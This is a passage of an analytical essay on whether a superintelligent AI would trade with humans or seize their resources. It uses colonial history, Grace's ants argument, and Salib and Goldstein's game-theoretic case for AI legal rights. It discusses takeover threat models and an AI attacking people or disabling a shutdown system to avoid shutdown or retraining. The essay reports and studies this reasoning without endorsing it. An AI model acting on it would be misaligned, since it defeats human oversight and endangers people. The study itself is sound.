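Yudkowsky also says that Ricardo's theorem did not show that Europeans would do best by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. According to the follow-up post, the theorem does imply that Europeans could get richer by trading peacefully, but it doesn't rule out that they could get even richer by taking the land, or both the land and the labour.

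Europeans in the Americas bought furs and deerskins from Native people on a large scale, and for a time in the seventeenth century Massachusetts accepted wampum, Native shell beads, as legal currency. Europeans paid for some of the land they settled, but they took a great deal of it through war and treaties signed under pressure. In Spanish America, they also forced many Native people to work for them.

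Whether newcomers to North America traded with Native people or took from them depended largely on what the newcomers wanted. A fur trader needed Native hunters, who knew where to find beaver and how to catch them, so attacking them would have cut off his supply. But a cotton planter who wanted the hunting grounds had no use for the hunters' skill. The Cherokee sold deerskins to British traders for much of the eighteenth century. By the 1830s, settlers wanted Cherokee land for cotton and gold, and in 1838 the US Army forced most of the Cherokee to move west. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but this didn't prevent the removal.

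Rivalry among the colonial powers protected some Native nations for a while. They could play Britain and France against each other until France lost its mainland colonies in 1763. After that, the nations that had used French support to bargain with the British had much less leverage, although they were no less useful as trading partners.

This history is an imperfect guide to AI. Epidemics killed a large part of the Native population, which made conquest far easier. Settlers also wanted the same farmland and water as Native people, while an AI might be content with desert. But the history shows that two peoples can both benefit from trade for generations, and that the stronger can still drive the weaker off its land once it wants the land more than the trade.

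### Why people don't trade with ants

Sceptics of trade with AI often say that people don't trade with ants. They usually mean that people are powerful enough to do anything an ant can do and take anything an ant has. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, calls this explanation "broadly wrong". Ants could do useful things for people, such as spying or cleaning pipes, and people could easily pay them in sugar. Ants could also agree to stay out of kitchens. The main obstacle is that people can't explain a deal to ants.

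If Grace is right, the comparison is much less worrying, because people and AI systems can already talk to each other. A superintelligence could easily ask someone to replace a cable. It might still find some jobs too complicated to explain, or slower to explain than to do, which is Newman's point about the time briefing takes. A person can follow many more instructions than an ant, but far fewer than another superintelligence could.

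Beekeeping suggests that exchange can work without language. A beekeeper provides a hive and protection, the bees make honey, and both can do well. But the bees have no say in how much honey the beekeeper takes, and a beekeeper who needs the site for something else can get rid of the hive.

Grace's argument explains why a useful exchange might not happen, but not what prevents theft when an exchange is possible. Europeans and Native Americans learned each other's languages and signed hundreds of treaties. Being able to communicate let them trade, but it also let the stronger side make threats.

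### Salib and Goldstein's conflict game

In the table, people were safe when attacking them was risky or took a lot of resources. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest making trade more valuable instead, by giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have. Their proposal is for moderately powerful systems, which could perhaps defeat people but would need a lot of resources to do it and might fail.

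Current law treats an AI as its developer's property. The developer has no reason to let the AI spend computing time on the AI's own goals, and would replace an AI that shared 40% of the developer's goals with one that shared 80%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and if it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the developer.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. People can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals.

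| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In an illustrative example, if people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AI therefore attacks whatever it expects people to do. People reason in the same way, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

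Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A law against deleting AI systems might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose an unopposed attack on the AI is worth 5,000 to people. Instead of attacking, they make the AI work for them and treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 of that value, while they keep 3,500. The AI is better off obeying than fighting for 1,000, and people are better off than if they left it alone and got 3,000. But if an unopposed attack is worth only 3,999, no division gives the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000.

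The AI would also find such a law hard to trust. Whatever the AI gains from the law comes out of people's share, so people would always be tempted to repeal it.

### How contracts could make peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their possessions. People and AI couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes.

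Without enforcement, small deals are prisoner's dilemmas too. In the paper's example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while cheating an honest partner brings 5. If courts make cheats pay compensation, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

A victory is worth 5,000 and a deal only 3, but each side can win only once and can trade for as long as both survive. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more from trade than it could have won by attacking.

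Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this count treats a deal in the distant future as equal to one today. If an AI can earn 5% a year on its wealth, having 5,000 now is worth as much as receiving 250 a year forever, and the AI would need about 83 deals a year to match that. If it can earn 30% a year by building more computers, it would need 500 deals a year. An AI whose wealth can grow faster therefore has a stronger reason to seize people's resources early.

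The model also makes peace look less attractive than it should, because the version with contracts simplifies by omitting the 3,000 that each side got from being left alone. With that 3,000 included, trade has to contribute only another 2,000, which takes 667 deals if future gains are not discounted.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Scholars of war have generally found that countries that depend on each other economically fight less.

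These findings concern people who could hurt each other badly and could not easily do without each other. The evidence from the Americas, where one side eventually became far stronger, is less encouraging. Trade doesn't always prevent war between equals either. Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

### Peace on whose terms?

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than that. But even when both sides prefer peace, the stronger one can demand most of the benefit.

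If the AI is more likely to win, the range of possible settlements moves against people:

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | Share people keep in a peaceful settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 1% | about 1–2% |

In the last row, the AI would still rather settle than fight, but people would have to hand over at least 98% of everything to avoid a war, and they could do so through legally valid contracts. Coexistence is worth having only if the AI also respects what people already own.

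Giving AI systems property rights might encourage them to trade with people rather than take from them, since an AI that relies on the courts to protect its wealth has some interest in keeping those courts strong. But it needs only the parts of the law that protect AI systems.

### Whether an AI would believe the promise

Contracts don't remove the danger of war even in Salib and Goldstein's model. If each side expects the other to trade, both do best by trading. If each expects an attack, both do best by attacking first. An AI therefore has to estimate how likely people are to attack it, and the amount of distrust it can tolerate depends on how much trade is worth:

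| Value of long-run trade to each side | AI trades only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

(These limits follow from the payoffs in the conflict game, if a human attack would come before the AI had earned anything from trade.)

So it isn't enough for trade to be worth slightly more than victory. If trade were worth 5,001, a rumour that a government was planning a mass shutdown would end the peace.

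The AI would have good reasons for doubt, because a new parliament could repeal its rights or tax away its earnings, and AI systems would have no vote. Salib and Goldstein answer that foreign companies can't vote either, yet most governments enforce their contracts and don't tax them ruinously, because mistreating them would end a profitable relationship. The comparison is reasonable, but foreign companies usually have a home government that can complain or retaliate for them.

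Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People could still force such systems to work for nothing, so paying them would be expensive and would show good faith more convincingly than a declaration. Thousands of honoured contracts would then build up a record, but it would mainly show how people behave when they have little to fear. An AI might reasonably wonder whether they would behave the same way once it was strong enough to frighten them.

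In the model, "people" decide together whether to grant AIs these rights. In practice, the companies that own the most advanced systems would lose part of their property, while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of war, so those companies would have good reason to lobby against the change. If one country granted the rights and another didn't, the same AI might be able to make contracts in the first country but be treated as property in the second.

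### If the AI stops needing people

The most serious objection is that trade with people may lose its value to an AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not protect people from an AI so powerful that it would lose little by attacking them and gain nothing by trading with them. They write that we are "dead either way" if the first AI that people consider for rights is like this.

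They think an AI would have to be very powerful to reach that point. Following Smith, they argue that an AI that is better than people at everything may still hire them, for example to look after its servers, as long as it is short of chips. They concede that if it is short of energy instead, it would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

Granting an AI rights could make matters worse if it used its earnings to become overwhelmingly powerful. Suppose people would have a 40% chance of surviving a conflict with a moderately powerful AI now. Suppose also that if they grant it rights instead, they are certain to survive unless it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and certain not to if it does. Granting rights then improves their chances only if the AI is less than 60% likely to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to reduce the danger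 on balance, but their model doesn't estimate this probability.

If people expect the AI to become that strong, peace may end before it does. In the model, the two sides cooperate only if neither knows when trading will end. If everyone expected the AI to be able to win easily by 2040, people would have a reason to attack in 2039. The AI, anticipating this, would have a reason to attack in 2038, and people would then have a reason to attack even earlier.

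Salib and Goldstein therefore want to attach duties to the rights. AI systems couldn't improve their own abilities without human oversight, or buy weapons or political influence, and they would have to keep records of how they used their computing power. They would also have no right to privacy or to copy themselves. An AI that owns property can be fined, which gives the law a way to deter it that wouldn't work on an AI with nothing to lose. But somebody has to detect the violations, and inspectors would face the problem Catalini and colleagues describe, that machines can produce work much faster than people can verify it.

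People could also keep the cost of conflict high. A shutdown system could deter an attack even if it didn't work every time. In the first table, raising the cost from 100 to 200 restored peace. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which might hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. But such a system could go off by accident, and an AI planning an attack would try to disable it first.

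### Many competing AIs

A single AI might be able to rob people without fear, but several competing AIs would have to consider one another. Suppose two equally strong AIs each have resources worth 1,000, and people have 300. If one AI took everything people own, it would be 30% richer than its rival, so the rival has a reason to defend people even if it cares nothing about them. But the two could also avoid a fight by agreeing to take 150 each. Spain and Portugal made a similar agreement in 1494, when they drew a line through the Atlantic and divided the lands beyond Europe between them without consulting the people who lived there.

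In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one reader suggests that reputation could also protect people, because other AIs, perhaps including some from elsewhere in the universe, would be less willing to trust an AI that had killed its creators. Another reader replies that a superintelligence would regard people as something like rocks, which can't negotiate, so other AIs would learn nothing from their deaths about how it treats its equals. People often judge one another this way. A businessman who cheats his partners loses business, but few would refuse to deal with him because he had cleared an anthill to build his house.

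Property law could make it harder for AI systems to single people out and take their property. If AI systems relied on the same property rules, and one that fell too far behind the others could lose its property, the weaker systems would have reason to worry about any precedent for taking property from the weak. They might then defend people's property rights to protect their own. This works only if they can't convincingly distinguish people from AI. A rule that protects everyone except biological owners would be easy to state, and every AI would know that the rule protected it.

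### An AI that cares a little

When Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to Arnault, he assumes that it doesn't care about people at all. Several readers object that Arnault is an odd example, since he has given millions to charity. One adds that people wouldn't be asking for a gift, only to keep something they already have. Another cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that a superintelligence might care at least slightly about what happens to people.

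Very slight concern for people could be enough to make a superintelligence leave Earth alone. Suppose the superintelligence that surrounds the Sun earns a trillion units a year. The light that reaches Earth would add 454 units, and people can sell it work worth 10. If taking the light costs nothing, it will leave Earth alone only if it values people's life there at more than 444 units a year, which is less than one part in two billion of its income.

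Yudkowsky replies that the size of the solar system then hardly matters. All the human bodies in the world run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a superintelligence that cared about people could keep them alive even if it had only that sunlight. He thinks the difficulty is making it care at all, and he doesn't believe developers know how.

A superintelligence that cares a little about people may still not leave Earth alone. Everyone's bodies together use 800 gigawatts, which would be worth about 0.002 units a year to the superintelligence, although growing food and running habitats would take more. If it valued people's survival at 5 units and nothing else about their lives, it might house them wherever that took the fewest resources and use Earth for itself. One reader warns that it might not do even that, because food and breathable air would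 take a lot of resources to supply once Earth was gone. Others worry that an AI might care about a distorted version of people, and keep them as pets or lock them into constant pleasure. For people to keep their land, their work and their say over their own lives, the superintelligence would have to care about those things too, and about the particular people who want them.
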